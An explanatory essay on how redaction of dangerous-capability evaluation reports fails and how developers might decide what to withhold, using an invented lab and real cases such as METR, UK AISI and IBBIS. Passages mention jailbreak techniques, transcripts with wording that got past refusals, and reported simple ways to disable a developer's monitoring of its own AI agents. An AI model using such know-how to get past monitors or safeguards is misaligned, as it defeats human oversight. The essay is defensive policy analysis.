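# Technical failures of redaction and what they imply for publishing hazardous AI evaluation results

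## What an AI evaluation report contains and how withheld content gets out

Redaction means removing sensitive content from a document so that its owner can release the rest. Courts, ministries and intelligence agencies do it routinely, and AI developers have started more recently. Before a developer releases a powerful new model, it usually tests whether the model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. It then publishes the results with some parts removed.

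Removing withheld content is harder than it looks. A common mistake is masking, which means covering content but leaving it in the file. A black rectangle over a line of a PDF looks the same whether or not the text underneath has been deleted, so the person who drew it may well not realize the text is still there.

### What a test leaves behind

Developers and evaluators call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of them use one of three methods. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as web search. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, many leading companies have committed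 to running such tests regularly.

An older test shows how much material one evaluation generates. In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, published a joint assessment of OpenAI's model o1. US AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges in which the player must exploit a flawed system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Its software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it inside an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record the model saw on its next turn. This continued until the model submitted the right string or had used 100 messages. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, against 35% for the best older model.

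Testing a model on 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt, can produce as many as 40,000 messages. Together these messages form the evaluation transcript, the full record of the questions and instructions the model received and of everything it did and answered. Cyber specialists from three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, read transcripts and gave their opinion of the model's strengths. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Both teams first ran a practice set, looked for places where the model had trouble for trivial reasons, and adjusted their prompts and software to help it. This work is part of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and training to draw out the most a model can do.

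So an evaluation that reports a figure like 45% also has a set of questions with answers, a method for getting good performance out of the model, and thousands of pages of transcripts. The public report contains only a small part of this material.

### Who publishes, and in what form

Developers publish the largest share of these reports. They usually release a new model with a system card, also called a model card or model report, that describes their safety tests and their judgement of the risks. Some also write risk reports, which cover the company's systems as a whole. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of its models. The next report, in August, ran to 186 pages.

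Independent evaluators write their own reports. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests how far AI models can act without human help. METR lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company. Partnership gives METR better access, but it also means handling companies' confidential information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see non-public information about how they monitor them. In return, METR let each company redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself.

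Government institutes are the least steady publishers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, has evaluated more than 30 models, but until its first public overview in December 2025 it mostly shared results inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has become less open. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. If the order existed in that form, it did not stop all publication, because in July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By November, CAISI had stopped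 publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). With CAISI no longer publishing, outsiders depend more on what developers and groups like METR choose to release, and on how well they redact it.

Evaluation results also appear in research papers, often with a dataset or code repository attached, as with Cybench. Full transcripts are shared less often. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) places them at the most open of three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators, and releasing them to the public would go further.

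### Why publish, and what can do harm

Publishing nothing would avoid every problem in the following sections, but the law is part of the case against it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can satisfy this requirement, and developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

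The other argument for publishing detail is that outsiders can catch problems. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need the evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little, and that a young science improves only if people can check one another's methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a good example. OpenAI's report on its model o3 included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The report stated that OpenAI had used a format with a single correct choice per question, which is easier than the format recommended by SecureBio, the organisation behind the test. When SecureBio ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Without the detail about the format, readers would have found it very hard to interpret the equal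 scores, which on their own suggest no improvement.

The details that help a careful reader often help a malicious one too, and test questions are the clearest example. A question about a dangerous procedure may give away little, but the question together with a top-scoring answer can reveal the procedure itself. Publication can also ruin a harmless question, because developers may train later models on text that includes it, and the test is worthless for a model that has seen the answers.

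Elicitation methods are harder to judge. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the testers did not try very hard, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing what they tried. But readers could also use a description of what worked to get more dangerous behaviour out of the same model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a matter of common interest, but methods for eliciting more of them as possibly too sensitive to share. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three developers' reports they examined gave a full account of elicitation or an example question. They do not claim that the developers left these out because they were hazardous, since haste or habit could also explain the omissions.

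Hacking tests add details of software flaws, which are useful to an attacker until the flaws are fixed. Details of safeguards, the filters and monitors meant to prevent misuse, can help attackers in much the same way. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts can expose weaknesses in safeguards, along with information about specific pathogens and the software that testers build around a model. Reports can also reveal partners' secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a detailed public report is more likely than a summary to expose proprietary information and details of internal systems, but adds that redactions can remove what readers need to scrutinise a conclusion. In its risk report covering the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text that would raise the risk of misuse and text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public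 benefit.

Reports also contain personal data, because people write the questions, grade the answers and take part in uplift studies. This is easy to forget in a document about weapons and hacking. McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to state graders' qualifications and how the testers recruited them, but let authors leave out whatever would identify an individual. If five graders all came from one small institute, their qualifications alone might identify them.

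### Three ways out

Suppose the publisher has decided correctly what to withhold. The content can still escape by three routes, and they call for different precautions.

Withheld text may still be in the file. A PDF normally has a text layer, which holds the characters a reader can search, select and copy. Drawing a black box over the text changes only how the page looks. If a laboratory reports on a model's baking and covers a cake's secret ingredient this way, a reader can drag the cursor across the box, paste the result into an email and get the word "cardamom". Several well-known redaction failures in court filings were as simple as this.

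Withheld content may be in a companion file, which is anything a publisher releases or leaves reachable alongside a document, such as a spreadsheet, a code repository, a log or the LaTeX source from which many scientists typeset their papers. Suppose a laboratory properly deletes an ingredient, cardamom, from its PDF but also posts the spreadsheet behind one of the charts, with a column headed "cardamom, grams". The preprint server arXiv distributes the LaTeX source of many papers, and researchers who searched that source found plenty that authors had not meant to publish. Evaluations are especially exposed because they generate so many files, and the person who redacts the report may never have opened most of them.

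Readers may also infer withheld content from what the publisher released on purpose. For example, if a laboratory reports that a model answered 30 of 50 baking questions correctly, including 12 on bread and 11 on cake, but blacks out the score for pastry, the only other subject, readers can subtract to find that the model answered 7 pastry questions correctly.

Inference is hard to prevent because there is nothing in the files to clean. The laboratory in the pastry example meant to publish every number it published, and the only remedy is to withhold something more or to state it less exactly. Even careful redactors leave clues of this sort. McCaslin and colleagues include in their standard an invented test question with a model answer, to show how a developer might redact one. The label in the question describes the missing text as a pathogen, but the matching label in the answer describes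 it as a viral pathogen, so a reader who compares the two can rule out every bacterium. Other labels give the approximate number of words removed. These labels help a reader judge how difficult the question is, and they do no harm in an invented example, but on a real question they would give an attentive reader more information than the redactor perhaps intended.

### Why a leak here is worse than in a court filing

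Most of what people know about failed redaction comes from legal and government documents. The techniques largely apply to AI evaluation reports too, but the consequences differ more. When a court filing exposes a name or a business secret, the harm may be grave, but a judge can order the parties to return the document and forbid them to use it. The people who could do the most with the information are often within the court's reach. A method for getting dangerous help out of an AI model works for anyone who has a copy, including strangers who downloaded it and aren't bound by any court order.

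Some leaks become less harmful with time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a proposal from an association of AI developers, would allow wider sharing of a model's specific vulnerabilities once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as twelve months. That makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but much less for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because the developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation. A leaked elicitation method for such a model keeps working on those copies for as long as people have them.

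Finding a leak also takes less effort than it did. Someone looking for a botched redaction used to have to pick a document, suspect a mistake and know which trick to try. An AI agent can try all of the usual tricks on every file a company has ever released. The institutes that tested o1 in 2024 gave their agents a command line, a Python interpreter and tools for handling files, which are enough to extract the text layer from a PDF or compare two spreadsheets. A publisher should therefore assume that somebody will examine everything it posts, including files that no human reader would bother to open.

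Developers already write with machine readers in mind. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable its monitoring of its own AI agents, but described them only in the unredacted version. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wanted to keep the descriptions out of search indexes and training data. The concern about training data is specific to AI. A leaked court secret ends up in newspapers and archives, but a description of how to disable a monitor could become part of what the next model knows, and that model may be the one being monitored.

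## Deciding what to withhold

A publisher does better to decide item by item which parts of an evaluation report are too sensitive to release. Judging the report as a whole is rarely useful, because a report with three dangerous pages may have a hundred harmless ones. An item is anything that can be removed separately, such as a question, a score, a transcript, a paragraph on method or a partner's name.

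### Three questions for each item

For each item, the publisher needs to know what a malicious reader would gain from it, what an honest reader would lose without it, and whether a less detailed version would be enough.

Information is worth withholding only if it would help an attacker more than public sources already do. Withholding a fact that any toxicology textbook contains protects nobody, however alarming the fact looks in print. But an answer that gathers scattered facts and puts them in the right order can help an attacker even if every fact is public. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks gives examples of hazardous content, including detailed information on acquiring such weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where that information is not widely known.

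AI agents make this comparison harder, because a reader may be able to use one to fill in what a partial description leaves out. In October 2026, UK AISI reported a test of whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. The answer affects how useful it is to restrict access to the tools themselves.

How much an honest reader loses when material is withheld depends on what the report concludes, so the publisher should write down the conclusion before deciding what to withhold. If the conclusion is that a model gives novices little help with a dangerous task, a reader who wants to check it needs the score, some human scores for comparison, and an account of how hard the testers tried, but not the exact wording of any particular question.

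If a malicious reader gains nothing from an item, the publisher should release it as it stands. If he does gain something, the publisher should release a coarser version that removes the gain but keeps what honest readers need, such as a range instead of a number, a summary instead of a transcript, or a category instead of a name. If no such version exists, the publisher should withhold the item and have an outsider check it. Vetted outsiders can still receive withheld material under stated conditions, an arrangement called managed access. The same questions apply to partners' secrets and personal details, with a competitor or a harasser in place of the malicious reader.

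### An invented report

Suppose a laboratory called Larkmoor tests a model called Heron before release. The test has five sets of 100 questions. Four sets cover ordinary chemistry, ordinary biology, statistics and reading scientific papers, and Heron scores 81, 74, 69 and 77 on them. The fifth set covers a hazardous topic, and Heron scores 58 on it, compared with 31 for novices and 72 for experts. Larkmoor has a transcript of every answer and a long elicitation prompt that raised Heron's scores considerably in practice runs.

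It also has two partner organisations. The Quillfeather Institute wrote the hazardous questions and is happy to be credited. Moss, a small laboratory whose staff graded the answers, has asked Larkmoor not to name it. Larkmoor concludes that Heron knows more about the hazardous topic than a novice and less than an expert, and that it can go on sale with extra filters.

Larkmoor might sort its material like this:

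| Item | Gain to a malicious reader | Loss to an honest reader | Coarser version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 ordinary questions | Nothing beyond textbooks | A way to judge the questions and rerun the test | Ten questions from each set | Publish the forty, hold back the rest |
| The 100 hazardous questions, with answers | Possibly a working procedure | A sense of how hard the questions are | One example without its key terms | Withhold, but publish the example |
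| Scores on the ordinary sets | Nothing | A point of comparison | Not needed | Publish |
| Score on the hazardous set | A hint about which model to use | The main result | "Above novices, below experts" | Publish the band |
| Transcripts of the ordinary sets | Little, after a check for stray details | Evidence of cheating, refusals and grading errors | A random sample | Publish the sample |
| Transcripts of the hazardous set | Procedures, and wording that got past refusals | The same evidence, where it matters most | Counts of refusals and of each kind of error | Withhold, but publish the counts |
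| The elicitation prompt | A tool that works on Heron | Evidence that the testers tried hard | Methods used, hours spent, points gained | Withhold the wording, publish the description |
| Quillfeather's name | Nothing | Knowledge of who wrote the questions | Not needed | Publish |
| Moss's name | The likely identity of a few graders | Little | "An outside laboratory" | Publish the description |

Larkmoor holds back most of the ordinary questions only because developers might train later models on them. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, recommends a similar compromise, in which an evaluator shares a representative subset of its tasks and holds out the rest for future tests.

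The hazardous score is the closest call, and many people would decide it differently. Nobody can learn chemistry from the score, but someone comparing several developers' reports could use it to pick the model that does best on the hazardous topic. That would help them only a little, and the exact score is the first thing a careful reader will look for. McCaslin and colleagues would want it published with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. If Larkmoor publishes the band instead, it should at least give the exact score to an outside checker. It must also leave out the total for all 500 questions, because readers could subtract the four published scores from it to get the exact score.

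A developer can fairly easily report how much effort it put into elicitation without revealing its methods, even though the elicitation prompt seems the hardest item to describe without giving it away. McCaslin and colleagues include a made-up example in which a developer reports using 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), 39 ways around content filters and 240 person-hours of work over six weeks. Readers can judge from these figures roughly how seriously the developer tried, without the report giving attackers anything to copy.

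### What an honest reader needs

Larkmoor can work from STREAM, a list of 28 criteria in six groups, rather than guess what honest readers need. McCaslin and colleagues drafted the list and then revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

Under threat relevance, developers state which kind of attacker and which ability the test concerns and what score would count as strong evidence either way, and they give a sample question with an answer. Under test construction, they give the number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers. Under elicitation, they state which model version they tested, which safeguards were on, and what they did to draw out the model's full ability. The performance criteria cover average and best scores, uncertainty, and results under other test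 conditions. The baseline criteria cover human scores, or a reason for not having any. The last group, on interpretation, covers the developer's conclusion, the results that would have changed it, a forecast of near-term performance, how long the safety team had to think before release, and any notable disagreement within the team.

For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum standard, a full point for meeting a higher one, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper.

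Very little on this list is dangerous, so a redactor can concentrate on a few items, mainly the sample question, the elicitation methods and the ways around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit details of these items without losing credit if an independent party, such as a government institute, receives the details and supplies a statement about them. The developer must also state in the report that it shared those details. For the sample question, the developer may black out major parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. OpenAI had already published a question redacted this way in 2024.

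The exemption is only as reliable as the independent party. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and an evaluator in that position cannot vouch for much. An example in McCaslin and colleagues' own sample text shows how much the exemption can let a developer withhold. The invented developer bases its conclusion partly on twelve threat scenarios that it cannot describe for fear of helping attackers, and it ranks this unreported testing as "important evidence". A panel of government experts vouches for the testing, but readers cannot check the scenarios themselves.

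McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer can therefore meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

### What three developers left out

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write the standard, used it to examine three reports from the previous spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose developers that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and whose reports were among the most detailed of the time. For most benchmarks, two analysts separately graded the report against every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the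 Gemini report. Before finishing, the authors sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for comment.

Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report, and eight were met in full. No single report met nearly that many. OpenAI's best-documented benchmark met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report met the other seven criteria, even in part. Besides the sample question and the full account of elicitation, these included a statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

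Danger might explain the missing sample questions and elicitation details, but it explains few of the other gaps. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed little beyond steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The expert scores were already public, so including them would have given an attacker no new information. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans, and one redacted example would have made that clear.

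The grades cover only three reports from one spring, all published before the standard, so they should not be read as a current ranking of companies. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Their results are still a warning to Larkmoor, because when a report lacks human scores, readers cannot tell whether the developer removed them for safety or forgot them. A developer that is careless about harmless details will also find it harder to persuade readers that its redactions are careful.

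### Labelling material before anyone drafts

Sorting material goes badly if it starts when the draft is finished. By then people have copied lines from restricted transcripts into slides, charts and chat messages, and nobody remembers where each one came from. Labeling material on the day it is created is much easier.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Staff put the level as a prefix on documents and Slack channels so that nobody has to remember how sensitive something is. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing. METR is strictest with information about unreleased models, including their abilities, when they are tested and who developed them. Only the researchers working on such a model can see its answers, and METR makes a separate private copy of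 its software for each evaluation.

Each unreleased model also gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "the playful-panda lab". UK AISI similarly uses one codename for each main company and another for each round of pre-release testing, according to its 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

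METR also lists easy ways to leak information by accident, few of which involve a document. A calendar entry with a revealing title may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, a sensitive discussion may carry through a thin wall, or an employee may bet on a public forecasting site about something she knows from work. A subtler slip is confirming that METR does not have access to a model. If staff deny having access whenever that is true, declining to answer on another occasion implies that they do have it. The rules on commenting about AI companies guard against a similar leak. Staff may compare two named models on public evidence, but they should avoid remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", presumably because listeners know that METR sees models that the public does not. METR trains new staff with mock questioning, and it logs slips and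 near-misses and reviews them afterwards.

Sorting data by sensitivity protects it only if each category stays in the systems meant for it. In an account of its security incidents, METR (2026) described four categories of data: published material, unpublished results from public models, results from private models or with hidden reasoning, and companies' most sensitive secrets. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed an endpoint for querying the database behind its public transcript viewer. It returned only public data by default, but a bug let a determined user reach unpublished results. The database should have held nothing from the two most sensitive categories, but some results from private models had been stored there by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had also touched the endpoint, but METR found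 no sign that they discovered the bug or reached private data. METR now runs its public applications on infrastructure separate from its internal systems.

Larkmoor can adopt most of this with little effort. It can label the hazardous questions, their transcripts and the elicitation prompt as restricted when it creates them, store them apart from everything else, and give Moss a codename before the first email goes out. It can also draft its report early, as UK AISI does, which writes, reviews and approves a draft report of results before it gets access to the model, mainly to save time and improve quality. Larkmoor could also use a draft with the scores left blank to decide which scores it will ever publish.

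### What the government institutes leave out

Government evaluators hold more dangerous material than most, and UK AISI has been fairly open about what it keeps back. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it withheld details of high-risk tasks and of how it ran them, saying this was to prevent misuse. It still reported that its biology and chemistry tests each had more than 280 open-ended questions, that people with doctorates averaged 38% and 48% on them, and that models normally attempted each task ten times. It also warned that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further for the task).

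It also left out the names of models and companies, in this case to show trends across the industry rather than compare products. That is a legitimate purpose, but honest readers lose a lot, because they cannot find out whether a particular model is dangerous. The institute also keeps part of its method from the companies it works with. In its 2024 account, it wrote that it wanted to share enough for companies to trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology", to protect the integrity of its tests. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

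CAISI has documented what it publishes more clearly than what it removes. When commercial secrecy or a private benchmark prevents an evaluator from sharing transcripts, NIST suggests sharing the test configurations and the method for checking transcripts for cheating. In their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave about as much detail on a simulated attack on a company network as a reader needs to judge the conclusion. They disclosed that the attack had 32 steps, that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, and that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, but they did not list the steps. They also explained that the result might overstate the danger because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm.

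The June order to stop publishing covered harmless results along with dangerous ones. Judging each result separately would rarely lead to such a broad ban. The order was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it produced with the centre, now renamed CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

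### Withholding too much

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claims. It also often suits the publisher, and outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. McCaslin and colleagues point to industries where this went badly wrong. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it.

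According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of AI systems, and NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Some of the 139 methods were probably hazardous enough to withhold. But publishing the number of methods, the kinds of harm, and the finding that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use would have helped attackers very little.

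The main reason for caution is that a publisher can always release information later but can never take it back. Its staff may also misjudge how useful an item is to an attacker, because they see it on its own while the attacker can combine it with everything else in print. Honest readers can often rely on a statement from an outside checker in place of a withheld detail.

The strength of that last point depends on how much time and access the checker had. If a government institute had a month with the transcripts and the prompt, readers lose fairly little when Larkmoor withholds them. If the checker had three days and a summary, nobody has really checked the claim, and Larkmoor ought to publish more or claim less. Either way, Larkmoor should withhold hazardous answers and a working elicitation prompt, because the possible harm is severe and permanent. That reason doesn't apply to human baselines,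 question counts or error margins, where Reed and colleagues found so many gaps.

A publisher can guard against self-serving secrecy by writing beside each withheld item who would misuse it and how. Larkmoor can do that for the prompt in one sentence. If Heron had done badly on statistics, and Larkmoor's best reason for hiding the score was that journalists might make fun of it, Larkmoor should publish the score.

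## Choosing who gets what, and in which form

Once Larkmoor has sorted out which material to withhold from the public, it still has to decide whether anyone else will see that material, when, and in what format. A summary exposes very little, but readers have to trust it. An archive with a vetting committee lets researchers check the work, but its contents could be stolen.

| Format | What it protects | How it tends to fail | When it fits |
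|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everything the writer leaves out | Nobody can check it | The evidence is hazardous and an outsider has examined it |
| Public report with a restricted annex | The annex, from general readers | Recipients pass the annex on, or no safe way to deliver it exists | A few known recipients, such as a regulator |
| Managed access | Data that other researchers need to repeat the work | Stolen logins, careless vetting, or a keeper that runs out of money | Many future applicants whom the publisher cannot name yet |
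| Private or gated test set | Questions and answers | Outsiders cannot judge the questions, and every run shows them to whoever hosts the model | Tests that the owner wants to use again |
| Encrypted public file | Answers, from search engines and casual readers | Someone finds or guesses the key, and nobody can recall the copies | Harmless tests that plain-text answers would spoil |
| Delayed release | Details, until somebody fixes the problem | No fix comes, or someone else finds the problem first | Flaws that somebody can fix |
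| Hash commitment | The whole text | Attackers guess short texts | Proving later what the publisher had at the time |

Most publishers will need to combine several of these options. For example, Larkmoor might publish its report, send an annex to a government institute, and keep the hazardous questions private.

### Summaries and annexes

A summary is the safest format technically, as long as somebody writes it from scratch instead of cutting down a copy of the full report, because text that was never in a file can't be recovered from it. The summary's limited space should go to whatever a sceptical reader would ask about first.

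Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasonable example of partial disclosure. It describes five unreleased internal tests of biology and chemistry in a few lines each and gives the scores. In one of them, BioMysteryBench, the model answers questions about unprocessed laboratory data, such as which gene the experimenters had disabled. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5%, against 48.8% for the previous model, and beat the human experts. Readers learn what sort of work the test involves and how fast the scores are rising, but not whether the questions are any good. A sample question would help, and Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one and still keep many of the benefits of a private test.

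An annex is a separate document for named recipients. Larkmoor could put the hazardous score, the elicitation prompt and the transcripts that support its main conclusion in an annex for a government institute. It should write the annex as its own file from the first draft. If it instead writes one long report and blacks out parts for the public, keeping that material secret depends on how well someone redacts it.

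An annex is only as secure as its least careful recipient, so the publisher should keep a list of who holds a copy. A government recipient may also have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so the publisher should ask which exemptions apply before sending anything. If there is no good answer, the publisher needs a different recipient.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish research with the dangerous parts held back failed, partly because nobody had built a way to deliver those parts. By 2011, two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted its paper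 to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended redacting both papers. The board feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The journals agreed in principle, but Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that they made this conditional on the US government setting up a way for scientists working on flu surveillance and vaccines to get the withheld details.

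No such mechanism was ready in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing the papers in full, and at the end of March the NSABB met again to consider revised versions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for communicating Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. NIH endorsed both recommendations in April, but by then the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revision, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) describes. The government then allowed the submission, and both papers were published in full, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June.

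This history suggests that a publisher should not promise to share withheld details with qualified people until it knows who will vet those people, who will send the details, and which country's law will apply. The Dutch export rules applied to a Dutch laboratory sending a manuscript to an American journal, and an AI developer with offices in three countries could easily run into the same trouble when it emails an annex. People sometimes also cite this history as proof that redacting science does not work, but that is too strong, because the board was judging revised manuscripts the second time and six members still voted against Fouchier's.

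Some of the alarm also came from what the first version of Fouchier's paper had left unclear. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that, after the board's reversal, the editor of *Science* promised the revised paper would state plainly that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The virus had killed only animals that received extremely high doses directly into the windpipe. That fact was reassuring and of no use to an attacker. A publisher worried about how a result will look should check whether the paper is missing harmless information that would explain it before removing anything.

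### Managed access and the IBBIS arrangement

A later group of researchers had the delivery system in place before they published. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against known dangerous sequences. From late 2023 a team led from Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite hazardous proteins, including the poison ricin, so that the new versions got past the checking software. The team did this work entirely on computers. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to patch the software, and held back publication until the patches were in wide use.

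Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts deliberated over what a scientific paper on the work could contain. Some wanted full openness so that the work could be reproduced, and others wanted restraint. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

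A researcher who wants the data tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS holds the material in tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. An applicant who needs only a table therefore does not receive the code. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive any material.

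Other publishers will probably forget the more mundane provisions. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting permanently, because an archive still costs money long after the grant or project behind it has ended. Since IBBIS holds the data, a scientist who suspects that the Microsoft team got something wrong doesn't have to ask Microsoft for the evidence. The separation is not complete, since IBBIS is among the affiliations listed on the team's next paper.

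Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the same arrangement again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. To test whether a customer could evade the patched software by ordering a rewritten gene in pieces, they cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into roughly 700,000 fragments and ran them through four screening tools. Two tools reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and updated versions of the other two did better than the originals. The paper contains the method, the performance curves and the formula for the score. The fragments and the record of which tool flagged which are available only on request through IBBIS.

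The division is well judged because any reader can follow the argument and see how performance falls as the fragments get shorter, but has to apply to learn exactly which fragments went undetected. The paper also numbers the four providers instead of naming them, so a malicious customer can't use the curves to choose which company to order from.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. It does not report how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many the committee has turned away, or how long a decision takes. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether honest researchers get access.

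A smaller publisher can copy most of the paperwork. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle dangerous biomedical requests, requires applicants to state their research purpose, intended use, institution and plan for handling the data. They must agree not to pass the material on, use it to make models more capable, or reproduce sensitive content in public. The benchmark's owners may also limit each applicant to the smallest subset that the research needs. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* adds audit trails, which record who opened what and when. Without one, a publisher that discovers a leak cannot trace its source. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) extends the approach from data to AI tools.

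All of this depends on people keeping their logins safe. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They reportedly used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model with help from details exposed in another company's data breach. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor. The weak point was an evaluator, whose job requires access the public cannot have. Larkmoor should expect that intruders are most likely to get in through its own outside testers, and should give each tester a separate login that expires when the work ends.

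### Test sets that stay private

Hazardous test questions need long-term protection more than most items do, because their owner wants to reuse them on the next model. The owner can keep the set private or gate it so that only approved users get access.

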